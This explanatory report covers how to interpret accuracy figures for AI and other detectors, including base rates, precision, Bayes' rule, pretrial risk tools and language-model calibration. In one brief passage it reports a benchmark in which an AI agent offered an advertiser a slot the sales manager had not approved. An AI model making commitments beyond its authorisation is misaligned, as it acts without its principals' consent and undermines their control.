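# How to read AI accuracy figures: base rates, calibration and the limits of "99 percent accurate"

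## What does an accuracy figure count?

Accuracy, in statistics and machine learning, is the share of cases that a system classifies correctly. Developers and journalists quote it for medical tests, spam filters, face recognition and programs that guess whether a student used AI to write an essay, usually as a single percentage such as "80 percent accurate" or "99.99 percent accurate". The percentage is an average over a collection of cases, so it can differ from the chance that a particular verdict is right. How far anyone should trust one verdict also depends, above all, on how common the thing sought is among the cases examined (the base rate). Where the system gives probabilities, it depends too on whether they match how often the predicted outcomes occur (calibration).

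### The four possible results

Suppose a detector checks 1,000,000 cases, of which 100 are real, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The cases could be card payments, 100 of them fraudulent, or scans, 100 of them showing a tumour. The detector flags 99 percent of the real cases and, by mistake, 1 percent of the others. Each case is either real or not, and either flagged or not, so it falls into one of four cells in a table that machine-learning courses call a confusion matrix.

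| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 (true positives) | 9,999 (false positives) | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 (false negative) | 989,901 (true negatives) | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

"Positive" means the detector raised a flag, and "negative" means it didn't. "True" and "false" indicate whether the detector was right. A false negative is therefore a real case that the detector missed. Each basic measure divides one count by another, and most of the confusion about these measures comes from losing track of the denominator.

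| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence) | real cases as a share of all cases | 100 of 1,000,000, or 0.01% |
| Accuracy | correct results of both kinds as a share of all cases | 990,000 of 1,000,000, or 99% |
| Sensitivity (recall, true positive rate) | share of real cases that the detector flags | 99 of 100, or 99% |
| False positive rate | share of the other cases that the detector flags anyway | 9,999 of 999,900, or 1% |
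| Precision (positive predictive value) | share of flagged cases that are real | 99 of 10,098, or about 1% |

Medical papers often give specificity in place of the false positive rate. It is one minus that rate, so 99 percent here.

Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse because both have the same 99 correctly flagged patients as their numerator. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain the difference by what a doctor knows at the time. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the model flags, but nobody yet knows who all the ill patients are when the model produces its result. The doctor does know which patients were flagged, and precision is the share of those who are ill. Someone with a positive result therefore needs the precision, but the advertised figure is usually a different measure.

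### The detector that never flags

A detector that never flags a case would be more accurate than the working detector. It would be right about the 999,900 cases that are not real and wrong about the 100 that are, so its accuracy would be 99.99 percent. The working detector found 99 of the 100 real cases and scored 99 percent.

Always answering "no" gives high accuracy for any rare event. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) point out that the accuracy of such a system is one minus the base rate. One of the problems they study is predicting cardiac arrest among hospital patients, which happens in roughly 1 to 4 percent of adult stays. A warning system that never raised an alarm would be 96 to 99 percent accurate. In its machine learning course, Google describes such a model as scoring 99 percent "despite being useless"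 and advises against using accuracy when one class is much rarer than the other.

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes a dispute in 1884 over the accuracy of tornado forecasts. Over three months that spring, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of whether conditions in districts of the central and eastern United States were favourable for tornadoes. He forecast tornadoes 100 times and was right 28 times. Another 23 tornadoes occurred where he had forecast none. The remaining 2,680 forecasts correctly predicted no tornado, which brought his overall accuracy to 96.6 percent. G. K. Gilbert soon replied that a forecaster who predicted no tornado every time would have scored 98.2 percent.

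Finley's warnings carried a good deal of information, since tornadoes followed 28 percent of them but occurred on under 2 percent of all occasions. By accuracy, he still ranks below a forecaster with no skill. Gilbert argued that Finley had treated "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally hard to get right. One remedy Gilbert tried was to leave out the easy correct negatives, which cut the score to 23 percent. The same year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure, sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which gave 52 percent for the same forecasts.

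An accuracy figure also depends on the record of right answers used to check the predictions. Finley's table counts only the tornadoes that somebody reported, and Finley conceded that the reports, from some 800 stations, did not cover the whole territory. A few of the 72 false alarms may therefore have been real tornadoes that nobody recorded.

### Why the ordinary cases swamp the figure

Accuracy can be written in terms of the other measures:

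accuracy = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − false positive rate) × (1 − base rate)

The first product is the share of all cases that are real and flagged, and the second is the share that are not real and not flagged. In the million-case example, the sum is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.99 × 0.9999 = 0.000099 + 0.989901 = 0.99.

Nearly all of the accuracy figure comes from the right-hand product, which covers ordinary cases. Only one case in 10,000 is real, so the left-hand product can't exceed 0.0001, even if the system detects every real case. Going from detecting none of the real cases to detecting all of them raises accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point. Cutting the false positive rate from 1 percent to 0.9 percent raises it by about ten times as much. So when real cases are rare, accuracy mostly measures how seldom the system wrongly flags ordinary cases and depends very little on whether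 it detects real ones.

The same formula makes accuracy a property of the detector and the crowd together. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, work through an exercise stress test for coronary disease, with an angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) supplying the right answer. The test flags about 60 percent of people with the disease and clears about 91 percent of those without it. With those two rates held fixed, the accuracy depends on who walks in:

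| Share of patients who have the disease | Accuracy of the stress test | Accuracy of giving everyone the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.4% | 95% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 63.1% | 90% |

The original study of 350 patients gave a different figure, 71.1 percent, because 65 percent of the people in it had the disease. Grunau and Linn stress that this proportion reflects whom the researchers recruited, so the figure does not carry over to a clinic with different patients. The right-hand column depends only on the base rate and takes a few seconds to work out. It is worth calculating for any accuracy claim because it shows what the figure has to beat. An accuracy figure that falls short of it is no evidence of skill, though the test may still be useful (Finley's forecasts also fell short).

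### From a score to a flag

Most AI detectors first produce a score, often a probability between 0 and 1, and somebody picks a threshold above which the score becomes a flag. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails that a spam filter scores at 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Changing the threshold can therefore change the same model's sensitivity, false positive rate and accuracy.

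With a higher threshold, a detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more real cases, and lowering the threshold does the reverse. The invented but plausible counts below illustrate this for a detector checking the million cases.

| Threshold | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (flag everything) | 100 | 0 | 999,900 | 0.010% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 99.000% |
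| Middling | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 99.898% |
| High | 50 | 50 | 100 | 99.985% |
| Above every score (flag nothing) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.990% |

Accuracy rises with each row down the table, so an engineer who tuned this threshold for accuracy would end up switching the detector off. This happens because accuracy counts every mistake equally. Compared with flagging nothing, the high threshold catches 50 real cases but raises 100 false alarms, so it makes 50 more errors in total and scores lower. A bank would probably be glad to check 150 payments to stop 50 frauds.

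The choice of threshold therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which is not a statistical question. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant to help surgeons choose between an advanced operation and a conservative one. The usual threshold is 10 percent. Using it means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, on the view that missing a cancer does far more harm. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5 to 40 percent reasonable.

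In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX at the 10 percent threshold flagged 414 of the cancers and missed 20. It also flagged 164 benign tumours and cleared 296. Its sensitivity was 95 percent, but its accuracy was only 79 percent. Most of the errors were false alarms, which the low threshold is meant to allow. The model had been underestimating the risk in this group, and when Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities, it caught more of the cancers but its accuracy fell.

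### Three things people report as "80 percent"

This report has so far used "accuracy" in one sense, but in discussions of AI a figure like 80 percent can have at least three different meanings, and a figure in one sense can't be converted into another.

ADNEX's 79 percent is its accuracy on a test set, where it made 710 correct classifications out of 894. Nearly half the women in that set had cancer, and the figure would change among women with a different base rate, as it did for the stress test. Scores for chatbots and other language models similarly come from fixed sets of questions. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes in its *New Report* of February 2026 between benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions on the test, and generalized accuracy, which covers the wider supply of similar questions. The generalized figure is more uncertain because the test's authors could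 have picked other questions, so two models with a clear gap on the benchmark may have no clear gap beyond it. Test-set accuracy also doesn't show how many of a detector's flags will be real in a population where real cases are scarcer.

A probability for one case differs from an overall accuracy figure. ADNEX might give one patient a 12 percent chance of malignancy and the next 97 percent, even though the model's overall figure is 79 percent. Because each tumour is either malignant or not, we can check such a probability only against the outcomes of many patients who received the same one. People easily overlook that group. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked the public in several cities what such a forecast meant. It means that rain follows on about three in ten of the days with that forecast. People in the European cities preferred to think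 that it would rain for 30 percent of the time or over 30 percent of the area.

A language model's stated confidence can differ greatly from its accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, a model must give both an answer and its confidence in that answer. When the exam came out in early 2025, according to Scale Labs, models got under 10 percent of the answers right, and their stated confidence was off by more than 80 percentage points. A reader can check a stated probability of 80 percent by looking at how often the model is right when it claims to be 80 percent sure.

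An accuracy figure can also be the share of tasks completed by an AI agent, a model that carries out work in many steps rather than giving a single answer. An 80 percent success rate could mean that the agent always completes four tasks in five and never completes the fifth, or that it fails at every task one time in five. The difference matters to users because in the first case they can learn which tasks not to give the agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates agents by the length of task they can finish at a given success rate. It reports that on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

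Repeating each task shows the difference. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated office workdays, running each of 100 tasks three times. The best agent succeeded on 68.2 percent of single runs. It solved 84.0 percent of the tasks at least once in three tries and 50.0 percent every time. Any of these three percentages could be reported as the share of tasks the agent can do. If every run had carried the same independent 68.2 percent chance of success, the agent would have solved only about 32 percent of the tasks all three times. If each task had been a sure success or a sure failure, all three figures would have been the same. The actual results fell between these two cases, as with GPT-5. The gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time grows with more repetitions. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), agents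 that operate a computer succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78 percent of tasks, and on all ten attempts on about 36 percent.

In one of the Barres and colleagues tasks, the agent plays a television programming director who has to move a local show. It did everything properly on one of three workdays. On the other two, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager had not approved, and on one of those it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had received it. Someone who hands over such work gets only one workday and cannot pick the best of three. For an agent in regular use, the important questions are therefore how many failures a success rate leaves over thousands of runs and how many runs it takes to establish that rate.

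## Why can a 99 percent accurate detector be wrong about most of what it flags?

In the million-case example, about 99 of every 100 flags are false even though the detector is 99 percent accurate. Only 100 of the million cases should be flagged, so the detector can raise at most 100 correct flags. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 cases, which produces 9,999 false flags.

The detector's sensitivity has little to do with why most of its flags are wrong. If it caught 80 percent of the real cases instead of 99 percent, it would raise 80 true alarms and the same 9,999 false ones, and its precision would fall from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. Halving the false positive rate instead would nearly double the precision.

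### Odds before and after a flag

Bayes' rule gives the precision of any detector at any base rate. It is simplest in terms of odds, the ratio of real cases to other cases, so a chance of 1 in 5 is odds of 1 to 4.

Suppose a detector checks N cases. The number of real cases it flags is N × base rate × sensitivity. The number of other cases it flags is N × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a flagged case is real, and N cancels out:

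odds after a flag = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [sensitivity ÷ false positive rate]

The left-hand bracket is the odds before anyone ran the detector. The right-hand bracket is the likelihood ratio, or how many times likelier a flag is for a real case than for another. So:

odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

For the detector with 80 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false positive rate, the likelihood ratio is 80. Before a flag, the odds that a case is real are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 80 gives odds of 80 to 9,999 after a flag, or about 1 to 125, which is again a precision of 0.8 percent. The flag is informative because it makes the case about 80 times likelier to be real, but the chance is still low because it started at 0.01 percent.

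The next table applies the rule to three detectors, each of which is right equally often on real cases and on the others.

| Share of real cases, and of other cases, that the detector gets right | Likelihood ratio | Precision at a 50% base rate | Precision at a 1% base rate | Precision at a 0.01% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 80% | 3.9% | 0.04% |
| 99% | 99 | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99.99% | 99% | 50% |

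Someone who reads "99 percent accurate" as a 99 percent chance that a flag is right is in effect assuming a base rate of 50 percent, at which precision equals accuracy for these detectors. When the error rate equals the base rate, for example when both are 1 percent, only half of the flags are right. For most flags to be right, the error rate has to be lower than the base rate. When a police camera scans a crowd for a few wanted faces, its error rate is usually far above the base rate.

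The relevant base rate is that of the group the case came from, which may be very different from the rate in the general population. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that never misses it but wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy people. A randomly chosen person who tests positive has about a 9 percent chance of being ill. The disease is much more common among patients who come to the clinic with a distinctive rash and a high fever. If one in ten of these patients had it, a positive result would mean a 92 percent chance of illness.

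### What an all-clear is worth

The detector with 80 percent sensitivity leaves 989,921 of the million cases unflagged, and 20 of those are real. When it doesn't flag a case, it is therefore right 99.998 percent of the time, even though it misses one in five real cases.

Almost all of that reassurance comes from the base rate. Before the detector ran, each case had a 99.99 percent chance of not being real. The detector's all-clear lowers the risk from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50,000. The same rule gives this fivefold reduction, using the share of real cases that the detector misses (20 percent) divided by the share of other cases that it clears (99 percent).

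The same detector's all-clear is much less reliable where people have good reason to suspect a problem. At a base rate of 50 percent, the all-clear is right only 83 percent of the time, so about one in six of the cases it clears has the problem after all. A hospital would badly mislead patients with strong symptoms if it quoted them the 99.998 percent figure from mass screening.

### False alarms in computer security

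Computer security researchers have known about this problem since at least 1999, when Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* examined it in systems that search network logs for signs of an attack. The paper begins with a medical test that is "99% accurate" for a disease affecting 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of having the disease.

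Axelsson then imagined a small office network with a couple of dozen users. Its computers write about a million log records a day, which Axelsson grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of those events are attacks. If a system detects both attacks and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 of the other events, it will raise about one false alarm a day, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be real. If it detects only 70 percent of attacks, the share of alarms that are real falls to 58 percent. But if it wrongly flags 1 event in 1,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2 percent of its alarms will be real, even if it detects both attacks.

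Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a system more than its ability to recognise attacks does. The expanded version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared the target of 1 in 100,000 with published test results. Systems that flagged any unusual behaviour raised at least ten times too many false alarms. The best systems that looked for signatures of known attacks came close to the target, though Axelsson doubted that the tests had included enough variety in ordinary traffic. Axelsson also noted that an all-clear from any of these systems would nearly always be right, and called this the fallacy "in reverse". On Axelsson's figures, even if a system missed nine attacks in ten, 99.998 percent of its all-clears would be right.

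Axelsson acknowledged that the scenario rests on guesses. Nobody had good data on how often attacks occurred, and the calculation treated all attacks as equally hard to detect. Axelsson wrote that proving detectors could never meet the target would take as much work as proving that they could.

The problem remained two decades after Axelsson's paper. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, estimated that false alarm percentages had fallen about tenfold at best since then, while the volume of data had grown by much more. Erbacher considered a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets (small units of data) an hour. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.37 percent of them would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check about 12 alerts an hour, so every shift would need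 nearly 37,000 analysts. The estimate is extreme because it treats each flagged packet as a separate alert, and Erbacher accepts that grouping packets into sessions would ease the problem.

The base rate can still surprise people who build detectors. *Living-off-the-Land* attacks use ordinary programs already on the victim's computer, so the malicious commands look much like harmless ones. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a machine-learning detector for such commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They later traced the excess to the base rate, citing Axelsson.

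### How strong a detector has to be

Bayes' rule can also be run backwards, to find how strong a detector must be for a given share of its flags to be right:

likelihood ratio needed = odds wanted after a flag ÷ odds before

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, uses this formula to assess the pretrial tools that US courts apply to more than a million defendants a year. These tools score a defendant's record and age, and some flag a high risk of violence, which can influence whether a judge detains the person. Pollanen's proof is the derivation above, solved for the likelihood ratio, and it holds for any method of raising a flag, including a judge's intuition. Pollanen says that epidemiologists already knew the relationship and that the new contribution is applying it to these tools.

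Pollanen tabulates the likelihood ratio needed for four levels of precision at five base rates:

| Share of flags that should be right | Ratio needed at a 10% base rate | At 5% | At 3% | At 2% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.0 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 | 33 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 19 | 32.3 | 49 | 99 |
| 75% | 27 | 57 | 97 | 147 | 297 |
| 90% | 81 | 171 | 291 | 441 | 891 |

In most places, police arrest between 2 and 5 percent of released defendants for a violent felony before their cases end. At 3 percent, the odds before a flag are 3 to 97, so a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half of its flags to be right. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios of roughly 2 to 6. With a ratio of 4, about 11 percent of flags would be right. Courts would have to detain about nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence, assuming that detention prevents it.

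The evidence for the range of 2 to 6 is fairly thin. Pollanen calculated one ratio directly, from public data on 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida, who had been scored by a tool called COMPAS. COMPAS flagged 39.6 percent of those who later reoffended violently and 9.2 percent of the others, which gives a ratio of 4.3. Because the data used a broad definition of violence, the base rate was 17.3 percent, and 47 percent of the flags were right. With the same ratio and a base rate of 3 percent, 12 percent of the flags would be right.

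For other tools, Pollanen relies on the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A review of 19 tools found a median AUC of 0.68 for violence, which usually corresponds to a likelihood ratio below 5.

Two county evaluations of another widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, allow a further check. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) covers cases in New Mexico, and Multnomah County, Oregon, published its results in January 2026. Neither evaluation reports a likelihood ratio, but both include the counts needed to calculate one.

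| County | Cases flagged for violence | New violent arrests among flagged cases | New violent arrests among the rest | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernalillo | 3,785 of 22,387 | 8.7% | 4.0% | about 1.9 |
| Multnomah | 485 of 7,077 | 10.1% | 5.8% | about 1.7 |

Both ratios fall just below the bottom of Pollanen's range. The comparison is inexact because both counties count some offences as violent that Pollanen's definition excludes. The Multnomah flag also missed nearly nine in ten of the people police later arrested for violence. The county already withheld the flag from judges, and its evaluators supported that decision.

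#### Objections and limits

Pollanen thinks the strongest objection concerns the base rate. Researchers can observe only the defendants who were released, and judges presumably detain more dangerous defendants, so the true rate of violence could be higher than 3 percent. Pollanen replies that even a rate of 6 percent would require a ratio of about 16. A tool with a ratio of 6 would be right half the time only if the rate were above 14 percent.

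A court could also flag fewer people. A tool's likelihood ratio usually rises with its threshold, so the court could raise the threshold until most flags were right, but the tool would then miss more of the real cases. *When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026), Pollanen's companion paper on credit ratings, considers a model with an AUC of 0.90, much better than the pretrial tools, and assumes that the scores of real cases and of other cases follow two bell curves of equal width. If the model wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other cases, its likelihood ratio is 101, but it catches only about 10 percent of the real cases. If it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, the ratio rises to 283 and it catches only about 3 percent.

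On the same assumption, a tool with an AUC of 0.68 would reach a ratio of 32 only at a threshold so high that it caught about one real case in a million. Real scores won't follow bell curves that far out, so the exact number is unreliable, but raising the threshold clearly can't make a weak tool both precise and useful. Rescaling its scores into better probabilities doesn't help either, because the same people stay above any given cut-off.

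Heavier policing can make flags even less reliable for some groups. Pollanen models two groups with the same 3 percent rate of violence and a tool that counts markers such as earlier arrests. In the more heavily policed group, people who will not offend have more of these markers. The tool catches 62.4 percent of real cases in both groups, but its false positive rate is 1.1 percent in the less policed group and 14.8 percent in the more policed one. As a result, 64 percent of flags are right in the less policed group and 11 percent in the more policed one. The figures are invented to illustrate the mechanism, and they assume that people who do offend have equally many markers in both groups. Relaxing that assumption narrows the gap in the share of correct flags from about sixfold to fivefold. In the Broward data, COMPAS wrongly flagged 4.9 percent of white defendants and 14.2 percent of Black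 defendants. This difference fits the model but doesn't show that policing caused it.

Pollanen states several other limits. The data come from one county, and new arrests partly reflect where police look. The 50 percent benchmark is an analogy with the legal standard of "more likely than not", and no court requires these tools to meet it. The argument concerns decisions to detain individuals, so it does not rule out using the same scores for planning or milder measures. The argument also depends on the outcome being rare. Police arrest 20 to 30 percent of released defendants for an offence of any kind, and at a base rate of 25 percent, a likelihood ratio of 3 is enough for half the flags to be correct.

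Very high precision is hard to reach even when the thing sought is common. In the credit paper, Pollanen treats the top rating, AAA, as a flag meaning "this investment will not fail" and interprets it as being correct 99.99 percent of the time. That requires a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 if half of the candidates are sound, and still about 1,100 if 90 percent are.

### When a second test helps

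A flagged case is more likely to be real than a case picked at random, so a second test starts from better odds. In the million-case example, the 99 percent detector flags 99 real cases and 9,999 others. If a second test has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it will flag about 98 of those real cases and 100 of the others, so about half of the twice-flagged cases will be real. A third such test would leave about 97 real cases and one false alarm. Each test has a likelihood ratio of 99, and the ratios of independent tests multiply, so two tests together have a ratio of 9,801 and are nearly as strong as one test that is right 99.99 percent of the time. But each test also misses 1 percent of the real cases that reach it.

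The World Health Organization's advice on HIV testing follows this logic. It used to recommend two consecutive positive tests for a diagnosis in countries where more than 5 percent of the people tested had HIV, and three where fewer did. WHO (2019) urged countries to move to three tests as their rates fell below 5 percent, so that at least 99 percent of diagnoses would be correct. The rates were falling partly because testing and treatment had succeeded. With more infected people already diagnosed, a smaller share of the people still being tested had the virus, so a positive result was more likely to be false. WHO later confirmed that all countries should use three tests.

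The 5 percent threshold is easy to reproduce. Suppose each test detects 99 percent of infections and gives a false positive for 2 percent of uninfected people, and the errors are independent. A person with two positive results is infected 99.2 percent of the time if the base rate is 5 percent, but only 96 percent of the time if it is 1 percent. At a base rate of 1 percent, a third positive result raises the figure above 99.9 percent.

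A second test doesn't help if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Running an unchanged detector twice on the same data usually produces the same flags. Two different tests can also share a weakness, such as reacting to the same harmless substance in the blood. If the second test in the million-case example wrongly flagged half of the first test's false alarms, about 5,000 of them would remain alongside 98 real cases, and precision would be only 2 percent. The second test's value depends on how well it separates real cases from false alarms among those the first test has already flagged. Its error rate in that group can be much higher than in the general population.

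People who ask several AI models the same question run into this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to the shared errors, though weaker models in the vote probably contributed. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it.

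Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different companies on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If the three models' errors vary by similar amounts, averaging their forecasts reduces that variation by only about 8 percent, compared with 42 percent if the errors were independent. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer.

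Developers can instead train a second model to detect the first one's mistakes. Bulgakov and Turchin do this for rare events such as cardiac arrest. The first model makes a prediction and generates an explanation, and the second checks the explanation and reverses the prediction if it classifies the prediction as wrong. In their worked example, the first model is right 70 percent of the time. The checker reverses 75 percent of its wrong answers and keeps 80 percent of its right ones, which raises accuracy to 78.5 percent. But the checker is also a detector, and its base rate is the first model's error rate. If the first model were right 99 percent of the time, most of the answers the same checker reversed would have been correct, and accuracy would fall to about 80 percent.

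## When a model says it is 80 percent sure, how often is it right?

Many AI systems give a probability as well as a flag, and a language model will put a percentage on its own answer if asked. These figures are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Models are often miscalibrated. In a 2026 test on unsolved mathematical problems, a leading model put its chance of success at 80 to 89 percent on each of eight problems and solved three of them. On some easier tests, models are right more often than their stated confidence implies.

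### Measuring calibration

To check stated probabilities, testers sort many answers into bins by confidence, for example one bin for 80 to 90 percent and another for 90 to 100. For each bin, they calculate the average confidence and the share of answers that were correct. A reliability diagram plots average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. The points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

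Suppose a model answers 200 questions, half of them at 90 percent confidence and half at 60 percent:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 15 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here it is half of 15 points plus half of zero, or 7.5 points. Papers usually write this as 0.075.

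The result depends on where testers draw the bins, because opposite errors within a bin cancel out. Suppose a model is right 91 percent of the time when it says 81 percent, and 79 percent of the time when it says 89 percent. Both figures are 10 points off. But if the model uses them equally often, a single bin from 80 to 90 percent will show 85 percent confidence and 85 percent right, and the ECE will be zero. Partly for this reason, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, rank models by the Brier score, which needs no bins:

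Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. At 90 percent confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The 200 answers in the table average 0.225.

The Brier score rewards honest figures. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states p, the expected score is

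q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The stated figure affects only the last term, which is smallest when p equals q. Exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

The Brier score also rewards a model for distinguishing its stronger answers from its weaker ones, which the ECE does not measure. If the model in the table had given a confidence of 67.5 percent (its overall accuracy) for all 200 questions, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score 0.219. If it had given 75 percent for the first hundred and 60 percent for the second, its ECE would still have been zero, but its Brier score would have improved to 0.214.

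ConfidenceBench has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and lower scores are better. Guessing at random and always stating 25 percent confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7 percent right and scored 0.103, the same to three decimal places as Claude Opus 4.6. A human volunteer scored 0.105 with just 70.5 percent right, so the volunteer's confidence must have been a better guide than Gemini's to which answers were right.

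### Calibration without discrimination

A detector could be perfectly calibrated on the million cases by giving each one a 0.01 percent chance of being real. Exactly 100 of the million are real, so the figure is correct and the ECE is zero. But the detector is useless, because giving every case the same score provides no reason to look at one before another. It has no discrimination, meaning that its scores do not separate real cases from the rest, and its AUC is 0.5.

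The opposite failure, in which scores separate the cases well but are badly calibrated, does less damage. A detector that gave every real case a score of 2 percent and every other case 1 percent would be badly calibrated, since every case scored at 2 percent would be real. But anyone who noticed this could set a threshold between the two scores, and the detector would then classify every case correctly.

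Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a milder version of this on unsolved problems. In August 2026 they asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them until the start of September. The team dropped 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly worded. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, while its probabilities implied that it would solve about 54.

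| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The ECE was 51 points. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by giving every problem 50 percent. Yet the model's confidence figures ranked the problems usefully, with an AUC of 0.71, where guessing would give 0.5. The model solved 24 percent of the 17 problems it put at 75 percent or more, compared with 7 percent of the others. A mathematician could sensibly use these confidence figures to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

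Nine successes are too few to estimate the rates precisely, and some came from linked problems that the same argument solved. The design probably also made the overconfidence look worse than it was, because the model picked the problems itself, and a list of problems with high estimates will tend to include those whose estimates are too high.

### What rescaling can repair

With enough past results, a user can correct poor calibration by replacing each stated figure with how often the model was right when it gave that figure. On the record above, "80 to 89 percent" would become 38 percent, "70 to 79 percent" would become 18 percent, and anything in the fifties or sixties would become 5 percent. Developers do this by fitting a smooth curve (Platt scaling) or a step function (isotonic regression) to the scores and outcomes of earlier cases.

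A rescaling f that always gives a higher score a higher result keeps the cases in the same order, and Pollanen proves that it therefore keeps the likelihood ratios the same. A case scores above a threshold t exactly when its new score is above f(t), so the two thresholds flag the same cases. The sensitivity, the false positive rate and the ratio between them are all unchanged. A staircase rescaling can lose information, because it gives neighbouring scores the same value and no threshold can then separate them.

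Rescaling does matter to someone who acts at a fixed probability, such as a surgeon using the 10 percent threshold for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. That is why ADNEX caught more cancers after Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities. Surgeons could have got the same result by using a lower threshold with the uncorrected scores, if they had known the scores were too low.

### When the base rate changes

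Calibration holds only for a particular mix of cases. Developers often train a detector on a collection in which half the cases are real, because a natural sample would contain too few real ones. Suppose the detector is well calibrated on that collection, so that 80 percent of the cases it scores at 80 percent are real. Where only one case in a hundred is real, a case with the same score has a 3.9 percent chance of being real.

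The rule for odds shows why. A score of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1. The odds before the detector ran were 1 to 1 in the training collection, so whatever the detector found in the case has a likelihood ratio of 4. In the new population the odds start at 1 to 99, and multiplying by 4 gives 4 to 99, which is 4 chances in 103. In general:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (new base odds ÷ old base odds)

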